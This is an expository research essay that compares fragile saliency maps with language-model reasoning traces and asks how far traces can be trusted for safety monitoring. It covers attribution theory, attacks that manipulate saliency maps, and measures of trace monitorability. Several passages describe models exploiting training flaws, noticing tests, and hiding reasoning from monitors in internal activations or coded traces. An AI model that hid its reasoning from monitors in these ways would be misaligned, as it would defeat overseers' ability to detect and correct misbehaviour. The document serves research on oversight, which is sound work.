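# Lessons from fragile saliency maps for trusting natural language reasoning traces

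## What saliency maps and reasoning traces are, and what trusting them means

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by looking at them. Researchers have therefore built explanations in forms people can understand. A saliency map (or feature attribution) scores each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the output. A reasoning trace (or chain of thought) is the text that a language model writes before its final answer.

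Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that a saliency map could change completely while the network's decision stayed the same, and that some kinds of saliency map barely depended on the network at all. AI developers now read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, and these traces may fail in the same ways. Whether they do depends partly on how similar the two kinds of explanation are, and they differ in at least one basic way.

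### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is a gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows the pixel's importance. An image classifier is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it. The coefficients of that function are the derivatives of the class score (the network's score for "dog", say) with respect to each pixel, and the map shows their absolute values. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the trained network.

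For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the derivative is 3 with respect to x₁ and 1 with respect to x₂, so the gradient map is (3, 1) for every input. A small change to x₁ moves the output three times as far as the same change to x₂. At the input (1, 10), x₂ contributes 10 of the output's 13, but the map still ranks x₁ first. How much a feature mattered can mean how far the output would move if the feature changed a little, or how much of the output came from it. The map is correct as a measure of the first, but it doesn't measure the second.

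The gradient can still be a poor measure of how much an input matters. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output depends on nothing else. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline (such as a black image) to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the change in x is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

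Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, come up often in this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores a feature by how much the model's expected output changes once the feature's value is known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

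These methods can disagree even on f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the data. If x₂ averages 10, then at the input (1, 10) SHAP gives x₂ a score of 0, the gradient gives it 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives it 10. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a single prediction cannot determine a list of scores, since infinitely many lists would fit it. Designers therefore add conditions, such as requiring the scores to add up to the output. Different conditions produce different lists, so there is no single correct answer to check a saliency map against.

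A map can still reveal a real problem that someone looking only at a model's accuracy would miss. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. The words that drove one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

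### Reasoning traces

Early reasoning traces came from prompts that asked a language model to think step by step. Today's reasoning models learn to write a trace through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, in this case mostly for correct final answers. Call the prompt x, the trace t and the answer y. The model produces the last two in order:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

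A reasoning model first generates a trace from the prompt, then generates an answer from both the prompt and the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the hypotenuse is therefore 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 30 cm. When it writes "30", the "13" is already in the text it is working from.

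The main structural difference between a saliency map and a reasoning trace is that only the trace can affect the output. A separate algorithm computes a saliency map after the network has produced its output, so deleting the map or replacing it with random noise would not change that output. The model writes a trace before its answer and uses it as input when producing the answer. If someone changes the 13 in the trace to 14, the model may well answer 31.

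It may also answer 30. The second factor, p(y | x, t), is conditioned on the prompt as well as the trace, so a model can work out the answer directly from the prompt without using the trace. In the extreme case, p(y | x, t) is the same for every t, and the trace has no more effect on the answer than a saliency map has. The trace can influence the answer because it is written first, but whether it does needs to be tested for each model and task.

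Traces are also produced differently from saliency maps, in a way that makes them harder to trust. A gradient has the same definition for every network, but a trace is written by the model whose behaviour is in question, and training can change what that model tends to write.

### What it means to trust an explanation

People who say they trust an explanation may mean several different things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this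 case, because the judge would trust it when they shouldn't.

A person can't judge whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it, because they would already have to understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the classifier when the map highlights punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the maps reflected how the classifier reached its output.

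An explanation is fragile if a small change in the input changes the explanation a lot but leaves the output the same. For example, adding invisible noise to a photograph might leave the network's label as "dog" but move the bright region of the map from the dog to the grass. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption under which fragility counts against faithfulness, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, the explanations should be similar too. They list this as an assumption that other researchers rely on, and they do not defend it. It may not hold, because a network could reach the same label through different reasoning. They also note that the idea is hard to apply to text, because a word can't be changed imperceptibly.

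Barez and colleagues break the faithfulness of reasoning traces into four criteria, including causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness. A trace fails causal relevance if replacing a step with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the written reasoning. Completeness requires the trace to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. If the triangle prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the trace fails both causal dependence and completeness.

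The fourth criterion, soundness, means that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, and it fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call all four criteria jointly necessary. An accurate record of bad reasoning is perfectly faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Their definition seems better for safety work, because safety teams want a trace to show any bad reasoning by the model.

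Saliency maps and reasoning traces probably cannot be strictly faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be cases where it departs from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should measure faithfulness by degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or type of input.

Monitorability is a different standard. A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's reasoning or actions to detect a stated property, such as cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines monitorability as the monitor's ability to predict that property accurately. Its score multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 0.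 The score depends on both the system and the monitor, because a monitor that cannot read French cannot use a faithful trace written in French.

A trace can also give a false account of where an answer came from and still be useful for monitoring. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, illustrates this with a made-up trace. A model faces a maths problem that is too hard for it, and the prompt also contains a clue, "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace the model fails to solve the problem, writes that in a dream it saw it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, later wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The account is false because there was no dream, and the trace never mentions the clue. But a monitor could hardly miss that the answer came from a sum unrelated to the problem, so the trace would be enough to catch a model taking answers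 from somewhere it shouldn't.

### Why developers read traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest case for reading traces. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper proposes an automated monitor that reads a model's trace and flags anything suspicious, so that developers can block the response, replace it with a safer action or investigate. When models have exploited flaws in their training or manipulated data, their traces have often revealed it in phrases like "Let's hack". Developers have also learned from traces when a model recognised that it was being tested, and when a test failed because of a bug in the testing software.

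Training partly explains why a model would put incriminating material in its reasoning trace. When a chat model thinks step by step because a prompt asks it to, its trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) contrasts this with reasoning models, whose training rewards traces that lead to good final answers and does not penalise what the traces contain. Content that would lower the model's reward in an answer can therefore survive in a trace, as long as developers do not directly reward or penalise what the trace contains.

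Korbak and colleagues give two further reasons, of very different strength. The first is necessity, meaning that a model could not have reached its answer without writing the trace. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers, only from earlier to later, each time the model writes a token (a word or piece of a word). A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to. A change in training could remove that tendency without making the model any less capable.

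The value of monitoring reasoning traces therefore depends largely on whether the most dangerous behaviours require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many do, especially those that require planning ahead while avoiding detection, but they treat the question as open. Even when a task does require a trace, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears there. The words might look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the network's internal activations, or the model might come to use words in a sense that no reader can decode. When a task needs no trace, a clean one is weak evidence of safety, although a trace that says "Let's hack" is still strong evidence of misbehaviour.

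For these reasons the position paper recommends adding trace monitoring to other safety methods, and asks developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. The industry has taken up at least some of this. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, recommends making monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes its model's results on the tests that Guan and colleagues released.

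### How much research already relies on faithful traces

Monitoring can tolerate some unfaithfulness, but many published papers use traces in ways that require more faithfulness. Barez and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers date from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted them into five levels, using excerpts of up to 12,000 characters that included the abstract, the conclusion and the text around any sentence about interpretability, explainability or transparency.

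The bottom level was for papers with no such claim about traces. The second was for papers that mention interpretability only as framing, and the third was for papers that show traces to readers as explanations but base nothing else on them. The top two levels were for papers in which a method, or an argument about safety or deployment, depends on the trace. The instructions to GPT-4o included a test for identifying these papers: which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces do not reflect the model's computation?

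By this count, 217 papers (21.7%) rely on the trace being faithful, 18.6% for a method and 3.1% for a safety or deployment argument. The rate was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%), and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, at 14 of 37 (38%). In law and finance it was 3 of 13. The overall monthly share showed no decline.

The headline figure is probably too high. Barez and colleagues also classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and rejected 10 that GPT-4o had put in the top two levels. If GPT-4o flagged papers in this sample at the same rate as in the full thousand, it flagged about 22, so they rejected nearly half. Most of the rejected papers used traces inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, without claiming that the traces explained anything. The true share may be closer to one in eight, unless GPT-4o also missed a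 fair number of papers that belonged in the top two levels.

The figures for medicine and autonomous systems went through additional automated and manual checks, but they rest on few papers. The medical figure, 14 of 35, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 56%. An earlier version of the survey, in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 244 of 1,000 papers overall, 16 of 42 in medicine, and 17 of 27 in autonomous systems. Between versions, the medical rate rose only from 38% to 40%, while the rate for autonomous systems fell from 63% to 38%.

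The top level includes papers that use traces to detect deception or support human oversight, on the view that these uses fail if traces are unfaithful. Guan and colleagues would dispute that view, because they hold that a monitor needs only enough evidence to predict the behaviour it is looking for. Some of the safety arguments in that 3.1% could therefore hold even if traces were shown to be unfaithful, whereas diagnosing a model's errors by reading its traces depends on the traces being faithful.

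## Why an explanation can change while the answer stays the same

A network's output at an input is like the height of a hillside at a point, and the gradient is the slope there. Two neighbouring points can have the same height but very different slopes. This explains why the simplest saliency maps, which use the gradient, are fragile, and the mathematics also shows when to expect this fragility. Reasoning traces change for other reasons, which have more to do with information than with geometry.

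### A gradient that flips

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of two numbers. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a small change to x₁ changes the output by the same amount and a small change to x₂ does not affect it. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each input changed by only 0.01, yet all the credit for the output moved from x₁ to x₂.

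Both maps are correct. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) stress that the gradient accurately measures sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after their attacks on image classifiers. The fragility is in the network. Still, if a doctor concludes from the first map that x₂ is irrelevant, that conclusion stops being true when the input changes by 0.01.

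Integrated gradients doesn't help here. On the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is always the larger number, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. At the other point, the scores swap. SHAP does better. If an unknown feature counts as zero, revealing x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and revealing it second raises the output from 0.99 to 1.00. The score for x₁ is the average of these increases, 1.00 and 0.01, which is 0.505. The score for x₂ is 0.495. These scores also swap at the other point, but they are so close that the map hardly changes.

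For a smooth network with output S, Ghorbani and colleagues describe the effect with the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes as each feature changes. If δ is a small change to the input, then

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map never moves. The simplest nonlinear model they consider is S = g(w·x), which takes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a curve g. Its gradient is g′(w·x)·w, and the relative change in each feature's score is

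(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

An attacker who may change each feature by at most ε maximizes w·δ by shifting every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size, that sum is √d, which is 10 for 100 features and about 388 for the 150,528 input values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Many changes that are each too small to see therefore add up to a large one. This fits the attack experiments, in which small images were harder to attack than large ones.

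But this simple model doesn't have the problem that Ghorbani and colleagues were studying. Its feature scores all grow or shrink by the same proportion. In their experiments, they divide each map by its total so that only relative importance counts, which leaves the map of g(w·x) unchanged. The output and the gradient also both depend on the single number w·x, so an attacker who changes one will normally change the other.

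A fragile map therefore needs a richer network. Two hidden units are enough:

S = v₁g(w₁·x) + v₂g(w₂·x)

The gradient is now a mixture of w₁ and w₂, and the slope of g at each unit sets the proportions. An attacker can raise the input to one unit and lower the input to the other so that S stays the same while the mixture shifts. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a two-layer network of this form whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The input change that moves the gradient furthest points along the weights of a single unit, while the one that moves the output fastest points along a mixture of all the units' weights. Because these directions differ, an attacker can change the gradient a lot without changing the output much.

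### Curvature and smoothing

The Hessian analysis does not account for the max example. The slopes of max are constant on each side of the line x₁ = x₂, so H is zero on both sides, and the slopes change only by jumping at the line. Many image classifiers also consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, because their units are ReLUs, which output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

To handle the kinks, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, consider the surface of all inputs that give the same output. An attacker who wants to keep the output the same has to stay on this surface. The gradient is perpendicular to it, so the map can change quickly only where the surface bends sharply. For max, the inputs with output 1.00 form two straight lines that meet in a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99,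 1.00) lie on opposite sides of the corner.

To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus, (1/β)log(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off the kink. A large β keeps the corner sharp and a small β makes it gentle. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two inputs p and p₀ on the same surface, and provided the gradient does not come too close to zero between them, the theorem states that

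‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here λ is the sharpest curvature nearby, d is the length of the shortest route along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. This route can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs, so two images that look identical may still be far apart as measured by d.

The same rounding works on max if we replace it with

(1/β)log(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂))

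| | β = 1000 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.525, 0.475) |
| Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | (0.00005, 0.99995) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| Output at both points | 1.000 | 1.064 |

The map still flips at β = 1000 but barely moves at β = 10. The sharpest curvature in this example is about 0.71β, and the points are about 0.014 apart, so at β = 10 the theorem limits the change in the scaled gradient to at most 0.1. The actual change is almost exactly that. At β = 1000 the limit is above 10, which guarantees nothing because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

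Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map from a smoothed copy of the network, leaving the original unchanged. A β of about 1 worked well for their classifiers, and the smoothed maps were substantially harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing.

However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different function from the one that made the decision. At (1.00, 0.99), small changes to x₂ don't affect the real function's output, yet the smoothed map attributes nearly half of the output to x₂. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU unit, the smoothed gradient equals the average of the ordinary gradient over random noise in the input. In the max example, x₁'s share of 0.525 is the chance that x₁ is still the larger number after noise with a typical size of about 0.18 changes the gap between them. The smoothed map is therefore a reasonable description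 of the neighbourhood, but it is wrong about the exact point.

### What an attribution cannot settle

SHAP was stable in the max example, but its scores can still mislead. At (1.00, 0.99) it gives x₂ a score of 0.495, yet raising x₂ to 0.995 does not change the output. Anyone who takes a positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output would be wrong here. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no way of reading such scores can rule out this kind of mistake.

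Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on an input and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image or the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

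The theorem imagines a user who wants to know how the output responds as one feature moves a short distance from its current value. The user has two candidates in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and sees only the attribution. Under two assumptions, no rule for choosing between the candidates can guarantee better results than guessing:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance, across models, of being right when one candidate is true, and specificity is its lowest chance when the other is true. A coin toss has a sensitivity and specificity of ½ each, which sum to 1.

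The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously near its current value and that the baseline sometimes falls outside that range, as a black image usually does. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions that match either candidate near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy this second assumption.

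The proof relies on the baseline. If a model has one feature, x, with a current value of 0 and a baseline of 1, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(0) − f(1), regardless of the values of f in between. One model might rise from 0 to 0.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.2 and then fall to −1 at x = 1, while another falls steadily from 0 to −1. Both get a score of 1, though a small increase in x from its current value raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. Conversely, changing a model only near the baseline changes its score but not its behaviour near the input.

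This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways. For the family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images.

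The theorem leaves several things possible. Attributions recover a linear model exactly. For small enough changes, the plain gradient can always tell a sensitive feature from an insensitive one, while SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail. A user can also run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in some features can move the output by more than 1%. With ten features, about 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. With one feature, the same formula gives about five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical only for narrow questions.

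*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) dismisses the theorem as unsurprising, arguing that a simple list of scores obviously can't capture a very complex model. That seems unfair, since the counterexamples need only a few linear pieces. The paper's own theorems show that attribution fails on very simple functions when a single group of features is correlated. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

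### Many traces, one answer

This geometry doesn't apply directly to text, because a trace has no slope. A trace can change even when the input stays the same, because the model picks each token partly at random. A model asked for 17 × 24 might write 340 + 68 = 408 on one run and 240 + 168 = 408 on the next.

In the notation of the previous section, the chance of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over all possible traces t:

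p(y | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

Two very different traces can contribute to the same answer, and both may be faithful, since the model may have done the sum in two different ways. Both gradient maps of max were likewise correct. Traces that agree may still be unfaithful, because a model might write the same derivation every time and never use it. The stability of a trace is therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness, and it makes more sense to ask how much the trace helps us predict what the model will do.

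Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a precise answer for properties of the final output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let c record whether the answer has the property. The mutual information I(c; t | x) measures how much the trace tells an ideal reader about c beyond what the prompt already does, and it is zero if the trace tells the reader nothing. Define the uplift as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best one that sees only the prompt. Then

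0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 · I(c; t | x))

So a trace with no information about cheating can't help anyone detect cheating. Because c depends only on the answer and the prompt, the information that the trace carries about the answer splits into two parts:

I(y; t | x) = I(c; t | x) + I(y; t | c, x)

Only the information about c helps the monitor. Suppose a model uses its trace to decide whether to write a program in Python or JavaScript, then cheats half the time regardless of what it wrote in the trace. The trace contains a lot of information about the answer, but none about whether the model cheated. Information about the answer is therefore necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

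A trace that carries information about cheating may still not help a reader predict cheating more accurately. Suppose a model cheats in 15% of cases after one kind of trace and 5% after another. The best guess is "no cheating" after either kind, so reading the trace doesn't improve accuracy, although it would help someone decide which programs to check first.

Anwar and colleagues identify two errors that make real monitors less accurate than the ideal one. An information gap arises when the monitor can't predict from the trace what the model will do, for instance because the trace is in a private code. An elicitation error arises when the monitor misjudges whether an answer has the property being monitored, even when it has the exact answer. The ideal monitor's accuracy exceeds the real one's by at most √(2E), where E is no larger than the sum of the two errors. A model that monitors itself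 has no information gap, which would explain why a model trained to write coded traces was the best monitor of its own traces.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are not very good at hiding information in text. An example in Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, fits that expectation. A panel of three language models saw a piece of code, another model's trace and answer, and the reference answer, so no information was missing. All three still accepted a claim that the code could overflow its memory, which rested on a basic mistake about how C measures strings.

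The theory has limits that matter for safety. It covers properties of the output, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that it extends to facts about the model itself, such as whether the model has noticed that it is being tested. Its formulas also leave out the effort needed to check the output. An ideal judge of programs could find the cheating in the code without the trace, but in practice a sentence like "Let's hack" is much easier to understand than a thousand lines of code.

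### When a model has to write

The main reason to expect useful information in traces is that a transformer has to write down intermediate results when a task involves a long enough chain of dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues add the empirical claim that models learn to write by imitating people, so by default people can understand what the models write.

Earlier experiments found traces that left out the real causes of an answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) explained this by arguing that the models didn't need the traces. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument. The tasks were easy enough to answer without a trace, so the trace could be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already computed. When a task does require a trace, the model has no answer yet to rationalise.

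How much can a model do without writing? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of basic operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen side by side don't lengthen the chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added at once, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the chain is at most

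11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20 steps. A calculation that needs a longer chain than that has to go through the trace.

The limit depends on the model's design and on what counts as readable. If a model passed its internal vectors from one reasoning step to the next instead of words, the chain would grow in proportion to the number of hidden steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts a block of text and revises it repeatedly, has a limit 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary Gemma model if nobody can read the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if people can.

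For now the limit is holding, at least among models whose designs are public. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) measured depth with a slightly different count and found that it had grown slowly in recent years, with no open model that reasons in words above 17,000. They are less sure about closed models. The traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, and a deeper design may be part of the reason. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the model's depth is less than twice GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues note that it could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

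The necessity argument guarantees less than it may seem to. The model can do at most 11,662 steps silently, and nobody has shown that planning an act of sabotage takes more. Complexity theory suggests that some kinds of planning can't be done in a short chain of steps, but those results rest on unproven conjectures and apply to problems that grow without limit. Depth also doesn't affect whether a trace is legible. Sheffield and colleagues count a trace as readable if the model originally learned its words from human text, even if later training has turned the trace into gibberish.

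Anwar and colleagues argue that a necessary trace must carry information about the answer, so it meets their minimum condition for monitoring. An exception is a model that can't do a long multiplication without writing out the steps but always gets it right when it does. Because every trace leads to the same answer, the mutual information between answer and trace, I(y; t | x), is zero, even though the model would fail without the trace.

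A more practical difficulty is that a task may require a trace even when the influence a monitor is looking for doesn't need to appear in it. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model may need to write in order to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through its layers, without having to mention it in the trace. They distinguish several levels of necessity for this reason, and in their experiments they found influences of this kind that the models almost never mentioned.

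## Experiments that alter the input

To test whether saliency maps are fragile, researchers usually change an image too slightly for people to notice, check that the network still gives the same answer, and measure how much the map changes. This method is harder to apply to reasoning traces because a trace changes from one run to the next even when the prompt stays the same, and new words don't always mean new reasons.

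### Attacks on saliency maps

Ghorbani and colleagues framed the attack as an optimisation problem. For an image x with map I(x), they looked for the change δ that solves

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and the same predicted label for x and x + δ

Here D measures the difference between two maps, and ε caps the change to any one pixel. D has three versions, which measure how far the scores of the most important pixels fall, how far the map's centre of mass moves, and how much of the total score lands in a region the attacker has chosen. The attack takes 300 small steps, each nudging every pixel in the direction that increases D. It then selects the image whose map has changed most among those that keep the original label.

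They ran this on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly. They attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. As a control, they also raised or lowered every pixel at random by ε. With ε = 8, about 3% of the brightness range, an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels remained in the top 1,000 after this random change, for all three methods.

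That figure overstates the damage from random noise. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share only about 20, so an overlap of even 20% is ten times what would be expected by chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly reshuffled the ranking of pixels within the same areas.

The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the bright region of all three methods' maps from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the label. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, but its maps changed too. Explanations that point to training examples instead of pixels were also fragile. On 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, an attack with ε = 8 left an average of only two of the original five most influential training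 images in the top five.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose what the altered map would look like. Their attack minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image, h gives its map, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, and g is the network's output. The number γ sets how much weight the attack puts on keeping the output fixed. In one example, the map of the altered image spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". For each of six map methods they ran 100 trials on a network called VGG-16, using the map of one random photograph as the target for another, so that a dog might end up with a cat's map. The altered maps closely resembled their targets. Every label stayed the same, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. The attack gave similar results on three other network designs.

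These attackers had full access to the network and searched for the worst case, but random noise can also change the maps. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added random noise to a handwritten digit, and several kinds of map changed substantially while the classifier's confidence barely moved. LIME was among the worst affected. It scores whole patches of an image, so a small change can switch an entire patch on or off.

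### A shift that should change nothing

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the gradient by arguing that it correctly reflects the network's fragility. That defence doesn't cover the test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), in which the network's sensitivity stays exactly the same.

In one experiment, researchers add a constant m to every input and adjust the network to cancel it. If a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, replacing b with b − w·m gives the same result on the shifted input. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), where the output is 13. Subtracting 1 from each feature gives (0, 9), and the adjusted function 3x₁ + x₂ + 4 still returns 13. The gradient is (3, 1) in both cases. But a popular variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives (3, 10) before the shift and (0, 9) after it, so the first feature loses all its credit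 only because the input was shifted.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a classifier of handwritten digits, shifting the pixel values from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Plain gradients passed and gradient times input failed. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, meaning the lowest pixel value in the data, but failed when the baseline was zero. Zero stands for black in the original range and white in the shifted one, so the map compares the digit with a black image before the shift and a white image after it. Both maps are correct for their own comparisons, but a user who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret either.

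A black baseline doesn't always protect integrated gradients. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the input by a hand-drawn cat, faint enough to leave the digit visible, and the cat then appeared as the explanation for the digit. The same thing happened with gradient times input and with integrated gradients under both baselines. PatternAttribution, which sets its reference point from the way the data vary, was unaffected. A person would notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion would be hard to spot in a map for audio or text.

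The two kinds of test detect different faults. Plain gradients pass the shift test but fail under attack. So does PatternAttribution, one of the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated. Averaging a map over noisy copies of the input makes it harder to attack, but Kindermans and colleagues found that a method that fails the shift test still fails it after averaging.

### Whether to expect a stable map

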